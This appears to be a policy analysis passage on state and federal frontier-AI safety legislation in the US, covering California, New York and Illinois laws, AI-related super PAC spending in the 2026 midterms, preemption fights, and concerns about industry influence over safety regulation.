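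Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several of the state's Democrats in Congress. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, made concessions in August. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers could record their safety tests before releasing a model instead of before training it, and the whistleblower rules became narrower. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 and that the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto.

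Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That probably wasn't his main reason, because a year later he signed a law that also applies only to very large models. The later law requires much less of companies, which suggests that the burden on them mattered more to him. Near the top of his veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

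### What three states passed

Newsom also recruited outside experts to advise the state, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. SB 53 had no equivalent of SB 1047's liability for harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would only have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down under an early version of the bill. The committee added outside audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed them in September 2025, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

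It is hard to tell who asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics all took part in the talks, and that Wiener said he could not recall many details. But the paper ties one change to bargaining with industry. Newsom's experts had recommended protecting all employees and contractors who reported dangers, but the final text restricted who qualified and what they could report.

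Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED. It said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with a near copy of California's SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) lists what her proposal removed, including the ban on risky releases and a duty to report security incidents. The final deal restored some of these provisions, and City & State New York (2025) describes the result as the California law with a handful of stronger terms. Hochul signed the bill in December, and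 the agreed amendments followed in March 2026.

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's explanation for her changes, which was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The American Prospect notes that technology interests that favored the new language had recently held fundraisers for her. However, Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cites sources who said her changes went further than the state's technology lobby had asked. Lobbying alone would not explain that, and she may have wanted to avoid making New York stricter than California.

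In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which adds annual outside audits to the California model. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. TechNet, a lobby for technology executives, objected that private auditors would make subjective judgments without national standards. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

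| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with most duties from 2028 |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
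| Largest fine for a first violation | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

The details of the three laws come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The laws' main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. The European Union can fine the same companies far more.

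Stigler's theory that industries use regulation to keep out newcomers doesn't fit these laws well, because they exempt small companies from most duties. Industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules doesn't fit them well either. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that already complies in California and New York will need only modest adjustments to comply with most of the Illinois law. The complaint is more justified for other state AI laws, which vary more.

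### The money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched one called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that had spent heavily against the industry's critics in 2024.

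Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit tied to the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. That condition has limited effect, because the money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free up other donors' money for campaigns.

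In a broader count, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, had spent $48 million by October. The Guardrails Alliance, backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million. The safety side was therefore not badly outspent, and as of late June it had spent more than the industry side, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million (Fortune, 2026).

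AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table shows where they spent heavily or took opposite sides.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
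| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary, and the Guardrails Alliance $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
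| Alabama 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Republican Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

The last three rows come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), which gives a lower figure for AI spending for Graham, nearly $4.1 million.

Industry could present Bores's defeat as a warning to other legislators, but the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Backing near-certain winners costs little and produces an impressive success rate, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows for the crypto committees. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected.

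These results don't prove that opposing AI regulation loses elections. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost without any AI money in their races. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters named issues such as the cost of living.

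Voters were clearer about data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Anton Leicht had warned that people with other worries about AI would come to outnumber the safety experts. In 2026, voters opposed to data centers probably did more than the experts to make candidates see industry money as risky.

### Attempts to override the states

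In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The ban would have lasted ten years in the House version, and the Senate version tied it to federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

AI safety groups lobbied against the ban, but it had more powerful opponents. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She briefly accepted a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, then withdrew her support and led the effort to remove the ban.

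A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed that December. NOTUS attributes both failures to opposition from both parties. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened their broadband funding. It also called for a federal law that would override state rules but leave state child-safety protections in place.

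That exception shows who had the most influence. It also improves the next attempt's chances, because a bill that spares children's laws could satisfy many of the people who stopped the first one while still canceling SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after this order. Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law the following summer.

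### Federal bills and a voluntary pact

In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
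- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Liability, which helped defeat SB 1047, is therefore back under discussion. But any bill will need 60 votes in the Senate and probably the president's signature.

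Anthropic had been circulating a weaker draft of its own, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

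The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises, such as the safety pact of September 2026, and the Biden administration collected similar ones in 2023. Encode AI describes California's SB 53 as turning the 2023 commitments into law, so a pact can eventually become a rule, though in that case it took more than two years and the state acted rather than the federal government.

### Whether a divided industry helps

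Pepper Culpepper and Kevin Young both found that business has more trouble getting its way when companies disagree. The state AI laws appear to fit this pattern. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which most large developers fought, and signed SB 53, which Anthropic backed. When OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, TechNet could not get the audits removed.

But the bills changed along with the companies' positions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after Wiener had dropped liability from the bill, and said the law required what it already did. DuPont similarly backed an ozone treaty once it expected rules anyway and wanted its rivals to face them too. A company that already publishes safety plans loses little when competitors have to publish them. A split among companies may therefore help the network pass rules that at least one large developer already follows, but help much less with rules that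 would cost all of them money.

The split is also narrower than the campaign spending makes it look. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would prefer a federal framework over separate state laws. If Congress offered a framework that suited them both, the state laws would lose their most useful defenders.

### Jobs, donations and access

The argument that the network is repeating the history of bank regulation starts with its ties to AI companies. Many members work for AI developers, and many others depend on money that people made from AI or on models that companies choose to share. Critics inside the movement worry about "safetywashing", in which a company uses its safety researchers' reputation to excuse building more powerful systems. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in the field still see certain developers as "good guys".

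The three state laws also resemble the Basel accord that let banks estimate their own risks. Each developer writes its own safety plan and decides what level of risk is too high. Suppose a company commits in its plan to hold back any model that helps more than 20 percent of untrained volunteers complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, and its next model helps 30 percent. The company could raise its limit to 40 percent, publish its reasons within 30 days and release the model. An Illinois auditor could then truthfully report that it had complied. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its plan exactly and still release something risky.

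The comparison with banks has limits. Basel II was negotiated in closed meetings that few voters knew about, whereas AI is now an election issue. AI companies also need the researchers who disagree with them. Brockman's withdrawn gift suggests that employees can influence how a company's leaders spend their own money. Safety advocates also attacked Anthropic's draft, even though the company is one of the network's main allies.

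Outside evaluators depend on AI companies most for access to models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access much like that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners whom governments station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. But unlike a bank, which cannot remove its examiners, Anthropic has no legal duty to keep METR's staff. From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the documents they need, but the developer will choose and pay the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because accountants mostly lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence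 from the companies.
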